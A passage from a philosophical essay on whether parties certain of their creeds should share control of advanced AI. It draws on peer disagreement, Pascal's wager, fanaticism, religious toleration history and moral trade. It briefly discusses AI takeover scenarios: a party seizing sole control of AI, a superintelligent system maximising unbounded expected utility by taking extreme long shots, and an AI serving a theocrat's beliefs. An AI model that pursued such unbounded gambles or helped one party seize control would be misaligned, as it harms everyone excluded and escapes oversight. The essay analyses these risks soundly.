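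On this view, if a believer is 99% sure of her creed and an equally informed critic is 99% sure that it is false, both should move to 50%. If the critic's values are the only alternative to hers, the share she should give them rises from 0.01% to half, assuming that value grows with the square root of the share. A believer who is exactly 100% sure still won't move under Bayes's rule, so the critic can only tell her that she should never have become so sure.

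Nobody knows whether a bishop and an ayatollah are equally good judges of religion. If you can't tell which of two people is heavier, you should decide much as you would if they weighed the same, and the encyclopedia entry suggests treating uncertainty about who is the better judge in the same way.

But the restaurant is an unusually easy case because the friends have a track record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a novice can choose between experts by looking at their arguments, credentials, biases and past successes, and at how many other experts agree with them. Believers and their critics disagree about most of these as well. For example, believers will see a seminary's graduates as well qualified, while critics will see them as indoctrinated.

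Philosophers who defend steadfast views think that a person can reasonably keep her opinion even when a peer rejects it. Peter van Inwagen argues that she may have an insight she can't communicate. Someone who believes she has experienced God can describe the experience to her critic, but she can't give it to him, so he is judging from less evidence. Michael Huemer adds that a person should give her own experiences more weight than other people's. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that a critic's opinion is only his reading of the evidence, so anyone who counts both the evidence and his opinion counts the evidence twice.

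Richard Feldman replies that both sides have private evidence. In his example, two honest people with equally good eyesight look out of a window at a college quad. One sees the dean standing in the middle, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share his visual experience with the other, yet Feldman thinks each should become much less confident in what he saw.

The example fits a mystic and an atheist quite well, since one reports a presence and the other reports nothing. But everyone agrees that a dean on open grass is visible to anyone who looks, while the mystic and the atheist also disagree about whether God would be. Many creeds teach that pride or sin blinds people to the truth, so a believer expects some intelligent critics to see nothing. Under the Equal Weight View, she can't use this explanation, because it comes from the disputed creed. She can reasonably ask why she should accept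 a rule that excludes what she regards as the best explanation of the disagreement. However, if she may explain away her critics like this, so may every rival whose creed has a similar teaching.

Alvin Plantinga defends the believer more simply. He argues that her creed still seems true to her after she has heard the critic out, and that a fallible person can do no better than believe what seems true. Defenders of the Equal Weight View answer with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. One line still looks longer after a person has measured both, but she would be wrong to still believe that it is. They also ask what the believer should do if 10,000 peers and superiors disagreed with her and the belief still seemed true.

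The view that people should lower their confidence when peers disagree with them has problems too. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists three. People's beliefs would shift with the opinions of those around them. They would have to give up nearly all their controversial beliefs, because people disagree about so much. And the view appears to undermine itself, because someone who holds it should give it up on meeting a peer who is committed to steadfastness. Justin acknowledges in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that other philosophers have severely criticised the view, and that one has written its obituary, but still defends it.

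The steadfast philosophers show at most that the certain actor may keep whatever confidence her evidence gave her, and it is hard to see how evidence alone could have given her probability one. But she does not need probability one to refuse, since even at 90% confidence her rival's best share is only about 1%. Disagreement should change her decision only if it lowers her confidence a great deal, and the view that would require so large a drop is the most disputed.

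### Other creeds with infinite stakes

Diderot objected to Pascal's wager on the grounds that an imam could argue the same way. J. L. Mackie later suggested that the only church offering salvation might be that of the Mormons, the Sunnis or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile pointed out that for every real number there could be a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity.

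The rival could be any source of infinite reward, even an inanimate pleasure machine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*. A secular movement that promises an endless supply of blissful lives could therefore make the same claim on everyone else as a church does.

Defenders of Pascal often reply that people can ignore invented gods because no tradition supports them. This reply doesn't help a party bargaining over AI, because real traditions support its rivals' views. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives figures of 2.4 billion Christians and 2 billion Muslims. A believer who isn't fully certain has to consider that a rival may be offering the true heaven, so the moral-uncertainty argument applies to her again.

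Suppose an actor thinks there is a 60% chance that her own creed, A, is true, a 10% chance that a rival creed, B, is true, and a 30% chance that both are false. Each creed promises an infinite good. If either creed is true, people can reach the good it promises only if the other does not have sole control. A settlement that shares control would keep that good within reach, whichever creed is true, for as long as the settlement lasted.

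| Who controls AI | If A is true (60%) | If B is true (10%) | Overall chance of the infinite good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 100% | 0 | 60% |
| B alone | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Both, in a settlement 90% likely to hold | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Both, in a settlement 80% likely to hold | 80% | 80% | 56% |

All four options have infinite expected value, so expected value can't help her choose. Schlesinger's rule is to back the most likely route to the infinite good. Under this rule, if she must choose between A alone and B alone, she should back A completely. Her doubts about A are no reason to give B a tenth of the control, or any at all. This is the believer's best reply to the many-gods objection, since she can admit that other creeds have infinite stakes and still give them nothing.

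If she gives A probability p and B probability r, she should choose sharing over sole control only if the settlement's chance of holding is above p/(p + r), which is about 86% here. If she gave A 90% and B 1%, the threshold would be about 99%.

Taking B seriously still makes some difference, because a party that already had sole control and gave B no chance would never risk sharing it, however good the settlement. If she had to fight for control at even odds, her chance of the infinite good would be 35%, the average of 60% and 10%. Any settlement more likely than not to hold would then give her a better chance than fighting.

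Duncan gives a reason to accept a rule like Schlesinger's. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. Someone offers you a free ticket that pays an infinite reward if you draw a black marble, or another that pays it if you draw the white one. Both tickets have infinite expected value, but nobody would hesitate to take the first. He thinks people can avoid the problem by treating salvation as an arbitrarily large finite good, H. If two gods have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and f is the net worldly advantage of backing the second, a person should back the first when

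p₁ − p₂ > f/H

As H grows, f/H shrinks towards zero, so the more probable god wins whatever the worldly costs.

Duncan then uses this result against Pascal. The wager is for people who lack enough evidence to believe in God, and Duncan argues that they also lack enough to say what God rewards. He compares a god who saves only Christians with one who saves only sceptics. The New Testament is evidence for the first, but Duncan doubts its testimony, partly because the gospels contradict each other and people who were not eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events. He concludes that a responsible person should not consider the first god more probable than the second. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so worldly considerations decide. In a dispute over AI, those would include whatever a war would destroy.

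Many believers would reject the tie. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals and therefore more probable. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, call the many-gods objection a formal rather than a substantive problem for the wager. Duncan's argument works best against someone who admits she has little evidence for her creed and refuses to share control only because so much would be at stake if it were true, but it won't trouble someone who thinks her evidence is good.

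### What reflection would change

Many absolute creeds depend on factual claims. The Nazis believed in a biological hierarchy of races, and a suicide bomber may believe that he will go to paradise. Someone who learned that such a claim was false might give up the commitment based on it.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that what they would want agrees. Althaus and co-authors regard the proposal as largely outdated, but the broader idea of serving idealised preferences is still current.

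Some disagreements would probably shrink under such a process. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many such disagreements and point out plain errors in reasoning.

An actor who is certain that her creed is true even has a reason to welcome reflection, because she should expect people to accept the creed if they knew more. She might still refuse because she believes that faith comes from grace rather than information, or because she distrusts the engineers who would decide what counts as knowing more.

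Althaus and co-authors doubt that reflection would change fanatics, who they think often want vindication more than truth. Someone who believes that God has revealed his final word sees nothing to improve and would regard any change as heresy. Becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him more devout and unwavering. They also quote the writer Holden Karnofsky, who expects some people to want an AI that promotes their religion and never helps them question it.

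In one thought experiment, the leader of a theocratic state gains access to a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen thousands of executions. To make him see the truth, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. The paper suggests that an AI acting in his interests would probably spare him this and try to make the world match his beliefs instead.

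This argument seems too quick. Its evidence for what the leader truly values is a lifetime of choices, but he made those choices while believing that God had ordered them, so they reveal little about what he would want if he stopped believing that. The same problem affects the example of Yigal Amir, who apparently killed Rabin partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. Presumably he thought those predictions came from God, so we can't infer from his act whether he would have wanted to fulfil them if he had thought otherwise.

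The authors may still be right about many fanatics, because hatred and pride can outlast the beliefs that first justified them. The result could also depend on what the AI does first. If it gives the leader accurate information and then asks what kind of person he wishes to be, he may give up the creed. If it first makes him as unwavering as he wishes to be, the information may have no effect. Forethought similarly points out that someone has to decide how much weight idealisation gives a person's first intuitions and how far it may take him from where he began.

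Ordinary people also vary in how much they want the truth. Althaus and co-authors cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. They also report that 30% of Americans would side with their religion if science conflicted with it. These answers describe attitudes to evidence in general, so they don't show how many people would keep a particular belief after long, well-informed reflection.

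Even if reflection removed every factual error, people might still disagree. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. People may agree today on goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly.

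If there are objective moral truths, a refuser can be wrong about her values as well as her facts. If there are none, she can be wrong only about her facts and her logic, so a refuser who gets both right and still wants sole control is not mistaken.

Reflection is also slow. A refuser's idealised self might agree to share after a million years of thought, but the actual refuser has to decide now. Forethought asks readers to imagine explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He might come to care about it after enough study, but not be moved by anything he could be told in an afternoon. An AI that served his idealised preferences would have to overrule his current ones.

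### How moral doubt can produce fanaticism

People who accept the moral-uncertainty argument have a problem with large stakes too. Suppose a woman is 99% sure of an ordinary morality, on which sharing control is 100 units better than giving all of it to a sect. She gives a 1% chance to the sect's own theory, on which its sole control is a million units better than sharing. If she multiplies each view's stakes by its probability, as MacAskill recommends, sharing scores 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the sect's sole control scores 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. By this rule, she should give the sect sole control even though she thinks its theory is almost certainly wrong.

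Lowering her credence in the sect's theory helps only up to a point. If she gave the theory a one-in-a-million chance, it would score 1 and sharing would win easily. But at that credence, the sect would win again if its theory put the stakes above 100 million. When a theory sets no upper limit on the stakes, no positive credence in it is low enough to guarantee that sharing wins.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that moral doubt is not the source of the problem, because someone who is unsure only about facts faces it too. Such a person should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, or to a future science that could produce astronomically good results. They think nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, and they expect the best one for factual uncertainty to be the best for moral uncertainty too. This is a fair defence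 of taking moral doubt seriously, but it doesn't help the woman decide what to do about the sect. She could avoid the result by putting every theory on a common scale or giving each seats in an imagined parliament, though she would then no longer be adding up the stakes each theory assigns.

Some philosophers accept the fanatical conclusion. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that for any modest value v and any tiny probability ε, there is some value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain.

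The main argument for this view uses a series of trades. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

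Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing such gambles has a serious drawback. A reckless theory implies that every trade is worth making, while a timid theory implies that at some point an enormous gain is not worth a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

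Wilkinson raises other problems with avoiding fanaticism. One is that a person's choices may have to depend on remote events she can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. This can happen if she puts an upper limit on how much total value can count. An extra happy life then adds less when the world already contains more value, so she would need to know how well the Egyptians lived before deciding how much to risk for someone alive today.

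Others look for a middle position. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with very plausible principles, but that the arguments for accepting it rely on more contentious ones. It recommends allowing some gambles to go unranked, so that a person need not prefer either the long shot or the sure thing. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* notes that fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive and that common sense requires a more moderate view.

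AI systems could have the same problem. Jake, a philosophy student, argues in *The Fanatical Problem in AI* that a superintelligent system would maximise expected utility and would therefore take extreme long shots when the possible gain was large enough. One commenter replied that such a system might have a bounded utility function, which puts a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. Jake finds such ceilings arbitrary and thinks they make additional lives count for less. The choice would matter for shared control because, if developers told an AI to maximise the expected total of several parties' values with no ceiling, it might serve only the party that claimed the most was at stake.

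Claims of truly infinite stakes make matters worse, because they lead to a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Pascal's Revenge". Suppose someone, religious or not, gives even a tiny probability to Pascal's being right about the infinite reward. She then faces the tie that Hájek found, in which every action has infinite expected value. If she also gives some probability to an infinite punishment, her calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

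Treating the stakes as large but finite avoids that paralysis but rewards exaggeration. Hájek worried that if salvation had a finite value, rival sects could endlessly outdo each other in the rewards they promised. Duncan thinks this takes the number too literally, since it only stands for a good beyond comparison. But parties that divided control of AI by expected value would have to use actual numbers, and a creed that doubled its claimed stakes would double its weight without persuading anyone that it was true.

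## The view that people can share power without doubting their beliefs

Many of the Europeans who first argued for religious toleration were firm believers. They wanted protection from others who were equally certain, so they looked for reasons for toleration that believers could accept without doubting their faith. If those reasons are good, someone who is certain how AI should use the world's resources could agree to share control without becoming less certain.

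### A licence that everyone would use

Kilcullen and Kukathas recount in *Bayle & Religious Conflict* that after the French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle attacked an anti-Protestant history, the French authorities could not catch him, so they imprisoned his brother Jacob. Jacob died in his cell in November 1685. Since Augustine, defenders of forced conversion had cited a parable in Luke's Gospel in which a host whose guests have refused his invitation sends his servant to find others and "compel them to come in". In 1686 Bayle published a long book arguing that Christ could not have meant this as an order to persecute.

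Bayle reasoned that if Christ had ordered his followers to force people into the true faith, the order would apply to every Christian, as the orders to be sober and to honour one's parents do. Every sect believes it has the true faith, so each would feel obliged to persecute the others. The victims could not complain of injustice, because their persecutors would be following a rule the victims also accepted. They could only insist that they were the true church, which was the point in dispute. In a passage reprinted as *On Tolerance*, Bayle warned that if such an assertion is excuse enough, "everyone will engage in persecution".

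Locke similarly wrote in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that "everyone is orthodox to himself". In a later dispute he applied the point to governments, arguing that if rulers must use force to promote the true religion, then every ruler who believes his own religion is true must use force to promote it.

People can accept this argument without doubting their beliefs. Imagine ten equally large countries with ten state religions, and a woman who is certain that only her country's religion is true. If every ruler imposes his own religion, one will promote hers and nine will drive it out. If none of them does, her missionaries can work in all ten countries. The more certain she is that her religion is true, the worse she will think it is for nine countries to suppress it. But she would judge differently if rulers of her own faith governed nine of the ten countries, so the argument is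 weakest for people whose side already holds most of the power.

Bayle imagined the emperor of China asking Christian missionaries what they would do about subjects who listened to them and were not persuaded. If the missionaries answered honestly that Christ had told them to use force as soon as they could, the emperor would have good reason to expel them at once, before their church became strong. An AI company that promised to share control only until it could do without its partners would give those partners the same reason to act against it early.

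### Proast's reply

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered Locke in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690). He took Locke's main argument to be that force cannot produce belief and is therefore useless for saving souls. Proast agreed that force convinces nobody directly, but he thought it could help "indirectly and at a distance". He argued that most people pick up a religion without much thought, grow fond of it because it is theirs, and won't listen to the case against it, and that moderate penalties might make them listen. He opposed burning, maiming and foul prisons, partly because such cruelty turns the victims and onlookers against the persecutor's religion.

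Locke's claim about rulers was harder to answer. Proast replied in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* (1704) that he had never said that every ruler may use force. He held that a ruler may use it only for the true religion and never for a false one, "how much soever he may persuade himself that it is the true". John Calvin had said much the same a century and a half earlier. According to Kilcullen and Kukathas, Calvin defended the suppression of heresy after Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus in 1553. He foresaw the objection that Catholics could then suppress Protestants, and answered that they could not because the Protestants were right.

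Proast is right that "you may use force if your religion is true" does not imply "you may use force if you think your religion is true", just as a surgeon's right to remove a diseased leg gives him no right to remove a healthy one that he has misdiagnosed. But a ruler can act only on what he believes, so a Catholic king and a Protestant king who both follow Proast's rule in good faith will both persecute. Surgeons can discover their mistakes through tests and by seeing whether patients recover, but the two kings have no test that both of them accept, so the rule restrains neither.

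Proast could answer that this does little harm if the penalties only make people think. He believed that everyone who looks properly for the true religion will find it, so even a misguided king would be pushing people towards the truth. Bayle had already published an objection to this. If the penalties exist only to make people examine their religion, they must stop once people have done so, whatever they conclude. If the penalties continue until people convert, they are forcing conscience. He added that nobody would let an interested party settle even a quarrel between two footmen over three half-crowns, and that a man who faces ruin for one conclusion and rewards for the other is in no state to judge.

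Applied to AI, Proast's rule would be that a party may take sole control if its values really are good. Almost every company, government and movement believes its own values are good, so if they all accepted the rule, they would all think they were allowed to try. An actor who is certain of her values might still secretly make an exception for herself, urging everyone else to share control while she prepares to take over. Bayle's argument gives everyone else a reason not to trust her, though it can't show her that she is wrong about her values.

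### Duties that a believer would not gamble with

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treated strong religious conviction as a reason for toleration. People behind his veil of ignorance know that they may turn out to have a religion whose duties they cannot trade for anything else. They have to choose between equal freedom for every faith and a rule that lets the dominant faith suppress the others. Rawls argued that anyone who chose the second rule would be gambling with her freedom to do her duty, even if she thought she would probably belong to the dominant faith, and that her willingness to gamble would show that she did not take her convictions seriously.

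Suppose she has an 80% chance of belonging to the dominant faith. If that faith is allowed to suppress the others, she has only an 80% chance of being free to do her duty. If all faiths have equal freedom, she is almost sure to be free. She might like the more unified society that suppression would bring, but no such benefit can make up for a 20% risk of being unable to do her duty, because she ranks her duties above all of them. This kind of ranking, called lexical priority, can make people refuse to share control, but in this case it leads her to share it.

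A committed believer can refuse to reason from behind a veil of ignorance, where she would have to set aside knowledge of her own beliefs. But while nobody knows who will control AI, she faces much the same gamble, because control could go to people who reject those beliefs.

His argument is weaker for a believer whose duty is to make other people worship correctly, because equal freedom would prevent her from doing it. Rawls discussed someone who thinks that God forbids any understanding with people of other faiths. He did not try to refute her, and said only that if people can agree on any principle, it has to be equal liberty, since nobody can expect others to accept less freedom than she has or to let her interpret their duties. This explains what terms a settlement would need, but it doesn't give the believer a reason to join one.

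### Whether these arguments still depend on doubt

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that toleration needs some doubt. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he looked for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. But a woman who was certain that her religion was the only way to be saved could reasonably reject rules that treated all religions alike. Barry answered that no view of the good life is certain enough to justify imposing it on people who reject it, a position he called scepticism. It allows a person to believe in her religion and live by it, but not to be certain of it.

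Rawls defended toleration in *Political Liberalism* (1993) but denied that he was asking anyone to be hesitant about her own beliefs. He explained lasting disagreement by what he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence on large questions is complicated, people weigh it differently, their concepts are vague and they have had different experiences. Sensible and honest people can therefore reach opposite conclusions. A believer who accepts this can still think that her religion is true and her neighbours' religions are false. She admits only that her neighbours can be mistaken without being unreasonable, and Rawls thought that this made it unreasonable to use state power to repress them.

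He may have been asking for more than he realised, because if sensible and honest people often get religion wrong, a believer has to wonder whether she is one of them. The argument from disagreement is meant to lower her confidence in the same way. Barry did not think anyone could consistently be certain of a view while accepting that others could reasonably reject it.

Rawls held that reasonable people must accept the burdens of judgment. The philosopher Leif Wenar objected in 1995 that this requirement excludes members of many religions that Rawls would want to include. These religions reject the burdens of judgment because they teach that the truth is plain to any clear mind and open heart, and they blame unbelief on sin or prejudice. Their members may still respect other people's freedom, but the requirement excludes them because of how they explain other people's errors. Wenar proposed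 dropping it.

The Catholic Church is a good example of what Wenar had in mind. In 1965 the bishops of the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, and in the same document repeated their belief that the one true religion is found in the Catholic Church. They based the right on human dignity and extended it even to people who make no effort to look for the truth. So toleration doesn't require doubt, or even the view that unbelievers are reasonable. But the bishops drew their reasons from Catholic teaching, and a Calvinist or a communist would have to find reasons in their own creed, which may contain none.

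Others still think doubt supports toleration. The philosopher Edwin Curley finds the arguments of Locke's *Letter* deeply flawed, and thinks Locke did more for toleration with his theory of knowledge. Reasonable Faith's *Is Uncertainty A Sound Foundation For Religious Tolerance?*, a Christian critique, calls basing tolerance on uncertainty untenable and even dangerous. It also discusses the philosopher Philip Quinn's more careful position, which combines uncertainty about religion with greater certainty about some moral principles, such as that coercing belief by violence is wrong.

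Quinn's idea only requires comparing two beliefs. Suppose a woman is 99% sure of her creed, but 99.9% sure that it is wrong to force belief by violence. If a preacher tells her that the creed commands such violence, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the creed is true and that he has read it correctly. She can keep her faith and conclude that he has misread it, which is how Bayle treated the parable in Luke. Her reasoning would fail only if she were as sure of the command as of the creed.

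People negotiating over AI can therefore ask each other for promises about conduct without requiring agreement on the reasons for them. If they asked a church to sign a statement that reasonable people may reject its teaching, they might lose the church's signature without making anyone safer.

### The Peace of Westphalia

Catholics and Protestants, each certain of their own creed, made an agreement of this kind in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. The war had killed several million people in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of mostly German states. Catholic and Protestant states both sat in the Imperial Diet, its assembly, where Catholics generally had the majority. In 1529 that majority had voted to stop the spread of Lutheran reforms. A group of princes and cities protested that no vote could bind them in matters of salvation, because each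 person must answer to God for himself.

The peace ended majority voting on religious questions, so the Catholics could no longer outvote the Protestants on them. Whenever such a question arose, the Diet was to divide into a Catholic body and a Protestant body, which would discuss it separately and then had to reach a friendly agreement.

The negotiators also restored church property and rights of worship, with some exceptions, to what they had been on 1 January 1624. After that, a prince who changed his religion could not make his subjects change theirs. When the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony remained Lutheran and continued to chair the Protestant body in the Diet.

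Neither side had to give up any doctrine. Officially, the religious terms would apply only until God brought the two sides to agree. Pope Innocent X declared those terms void, but the negotiators had expected a protest and had included a clause that denied it legal force. The Catholic princes kept to the treaty. The Empire lasted until 1806 and never had another religious war on that scale.

Many people got little or nothing from the peace. It covered Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, and barred any other Christian confession, so Anabaptists had no protection. Jews still depended on separate privileges that rulers could withdraw. The Habsburg emperor kept the right to impose Catholicism in most of his own lands. Elsewhere, rulers could expel subjects whose form of worship had no legal standing in 1624, but had to give them time to leave. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about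 20,000 Protestants to leave and gave many of them far less time than the treaty required.

The negotiators represented states with armies, and they protected the faiths those armies backed. An agreement among AI companies and governments could easily favor the values of powerful groups in the same way. The voting rule also let each side block the other. That is acceptable when both can live with things as they are, but it could be dangerous in an emergency that required a quick joint decision.

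### Trading without agreeing

Forethought sees a similar danger in letting majorities decide how AI uses the world's resources, because a majority might ban something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values above all else. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to present-day bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries have criminalised these drugs, but they may be among the best things money can buy for someone who thinks that only pleasure matters.

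A veto would protect the minority, but both sides could gain from a moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party better off by its own moral view. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. The trade works because they care about different things, even though neither has persuaded the other.

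The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where it exists. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the small group could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also trade if they differ in which places they value, how soon they want things or how much risk they will accept.

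MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a single society of people who are both blissful and wise.

A simple model shows when pooling resources in this way is worthwhile. Suppose the value each side gets is linear in resources, and a unit spent on a joint project gives each side a fraction h of what it would get from a unit spent purely on its own aims. If each side controls half the resources and spends them separately, each gets 0.5. If they put everything into the joint project, each gets h. Both sides therefore do better by pooling when h is above 0.5.

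The same threshold applies even when power is very unequal. Suppose h is 0.75 and one side controls 80% of the resources. If the two sides spend separately, they get 0.8 and 0.2. If they put half of all resources into the joint project and the stronger side spends the other half on itself, the stronger side gets 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 and the weaker side gets 0.375, so both do better. A party that has already won could therefore still gain from trading with those who have a little left.

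MacAskill and Moorhouse use two worshippers to show when this fails. Annie and Bob now agree that worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values seem closer to Bob's. A forest can contain a shrine, but no act of worship is addressed to both gods, so in the model h is zero for Annie and Bob.

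Annie and Bob can still share control. Each can hold half the world and worship there in peace, although neither gains from pooling what they have. Sharing becomes difficult only if Annie also believes she must stop Bob's worship wherever it happens.

MacAskill thinks that compromise of this kind, combined with some people working out what is truly good, is the most likely route to a near-best future, but he doesn't think such a future is very likely. He guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5–10% of what it could be. One reason is that many people may have only linear wishes left once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves, and two groups with such wishes will seldom find a joint project that serves both well. Another is that some groups may profit from threats instead of trades.

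### Values that leave little to trade

Althaus and co-authors doubt that moral trade would work with ideological fanatics. They argue that fanatical values are often incompatible with other people's. Nazism, for example, required the elimination of the Jews, so no arrangement could satisfy both the Nazis and the Jews. Fanatics also tend to want ever more resources for their cause. They are intolerant too, as when various religious fundamentalists object to divorce, music and most books. Many fanatics would regard the trade itself as a betrayal. Althaus and co-authors conclude that including fanatics in shared deliberation could prevent trades among everyone else.

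Incompatibility is the strongest part of this argument. When one side wants the other not to exist, there is nothing to negotiate. The other two traits are smaller obstacles. A party that always wants more can still prefer a secure share to a war, as parties with linear value do. Intolerance can even create opportunities for trade. A sect that detests music might give up a great deal to keep one sacred region silent, and the musicians could easily move elsewhere. This trade only works if the sect cares much more about some places than others. It could also give people a reason to start doing offensive things so that they can win concessions for stopping.

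Nazism is also an extreme example, and Althaus and co-authors do not measure how many people hold values incompatible in this sense. The sect that hates music may be as certain as the movement that wants to exterminate a people, but only the sect has something to offer the rest of the world.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Forethought expects large numbers of AI delegates to find deals with very little effort, but even parties with compatible values need to trust each other. If unbreakable contracts became possible, it would matter much less who became stronger later. Two rivals could agree to an even split before either knew who would be stronger, and the winner could not back out.

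The parties could uphold an agreement without an outside enforcer if each ran its affairs through AI systems that all the parties had inspected and that would refuse any order to break the agreement. But they would have to be sure that the inspection showed what the systems would really do, and that no party had another system hidden. Nobody has shown how to verify either reliably.

Unbreakable contracts like these may suit people who are certain of their beliefs better than people who have doubts. Someone who expects to learn more about ethics would be wary of signing one without a clause that let her revise it. A believer who expects never to change her mind gives up less by binding herself. The exception is a believer whose creed forbids the agreement, because she would object even more to a contract she could not break.

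Making a contract enforceable also does not make its terms fair. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends on how much power each party has and on what would happen without an agreement. A party that expected to be much stronger in five years would have little reason to accept an equal share today.

### Whether a prudential truce lasts

Without such contracts, the parties might have only a truce that each side keeps because it expects to do worse by breaking it, which philosophers call a modus vivendi. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls used sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants as his example. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so if either had become dominant, it would have had no reason to tolerate the other.

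This is roughly what happened in France. In 1598 Henry IV ended decades of civil war with the Edict of Nantes, which allowed Protestants to worship publicly in certain areas and, as Kilcullen and Kukathas note, gave them a number of fortresses as security against attack. The crown defeated the Protestants in the 1620s and took the fortresses in 1629, but let them keep their freedom of worship. They stayed loyal when nobles rebelled against the young Louis XIV, and he publicly thanked them for it. He then closed their colleges and most of their churches, and filled their homes with soldiers who looted, raped and beat their hosts. In 1685 he revoked the edict, and hundreds of thousands of Protestants left the country.

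The French truce outlived the balance of power behind it by 56 years, so a shift in power doesn't always end toleration right away. But during those years the Protestants had only the king's goodwill to rely on. The German settlement was more secure. No single prince had granted it, so none could revoke it. Both faiths also had strong states on their side, and France and Sweden had guaranteed the treaty.

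A truce can withstand more if the parties care about keeping their word. Suppose two parties with linear value have split a prize evenly, and a war would destroy 20% of it. If only prudence restrains them, one side will attack once its chance of winning is above 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the share it already has. If it also counts breaking its word as a loss worth 10% of the prize, it will attack only once its chance is above 75%. If it counts that loss as 30% or more, it will not attack even when it is certain to win.

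Fanatics may be especially hard to trust. Althaus and co-authors suggest that people find a fanatic's threats more believable than his promises because they know he considers them evil. The Soviet Union and Finland went to war in 1939 partly because the Finns could not trust Stalin to stop at his first territorial demands. Less than two years later, Hitler broke his pact with Stalin and invaded the Soviet Union.

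Rawls hoped that people who first accept fair rules only as a truce might, after living under them long enough, come to value them for their own sake and find support for them in their own religion. The Catholic Church eventually did. But the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right 317 years after the Peace of Westphalia, which Innocent X had condemned, and the balance of power among those who build AI could change within a few years.

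## Rules that limit what any party can claim, win or lose

A bounded-stakes rule caps what any party to a settlement over AI can claim, win or lose. Without a cap, if the parties added up how much each said was at stake, the one that named the largest number would get its way. To limit the stakes, the parties could put every claim on the same scale, give each party a fixed number of votes, let each govern its own domain, or guarantee everyone a minimum and ban threats.

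### Putting every claim on the same scale

Suppose three parties are deciding who will control AI. One is an absolutist, which cares far more about sole control than about anything else. It assigns a value of 1,000,000 to its own control, 10 to a partition that gives each party a territory, and 0 to control by anyone else. The other two are moderates, and each assigns 10 to its own control, 9 to partition, and 0 to control by anyone else.

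Scaling these ratings sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, with the others placed in proportion. Partition is then worth 0.9 to each moderate and 0.00001 to the absolutist. The table shows the total ratings before and after scaling. The last column includes a second absolutist that wants exactly what the first wants.

| Outcome | Raw total | Scaled total | Scaled total with a second absolutist |
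| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control by the absolutist | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Partition | 28 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Control by one moderate | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Scaling limits how much a party can gain by caring more than the others, or by saying it does. Even a party that claimed an infinite stake in its own control would score only 1 for it. But absolutists who share a creed can still win if there are enough of them, and they don't need a majority. If moderates rate partition at m, the absolutists win once they make up more than m/(1 + m) of the parties. That threshold is 47% when m is 0.9 and 37.5% when m is 0.6.

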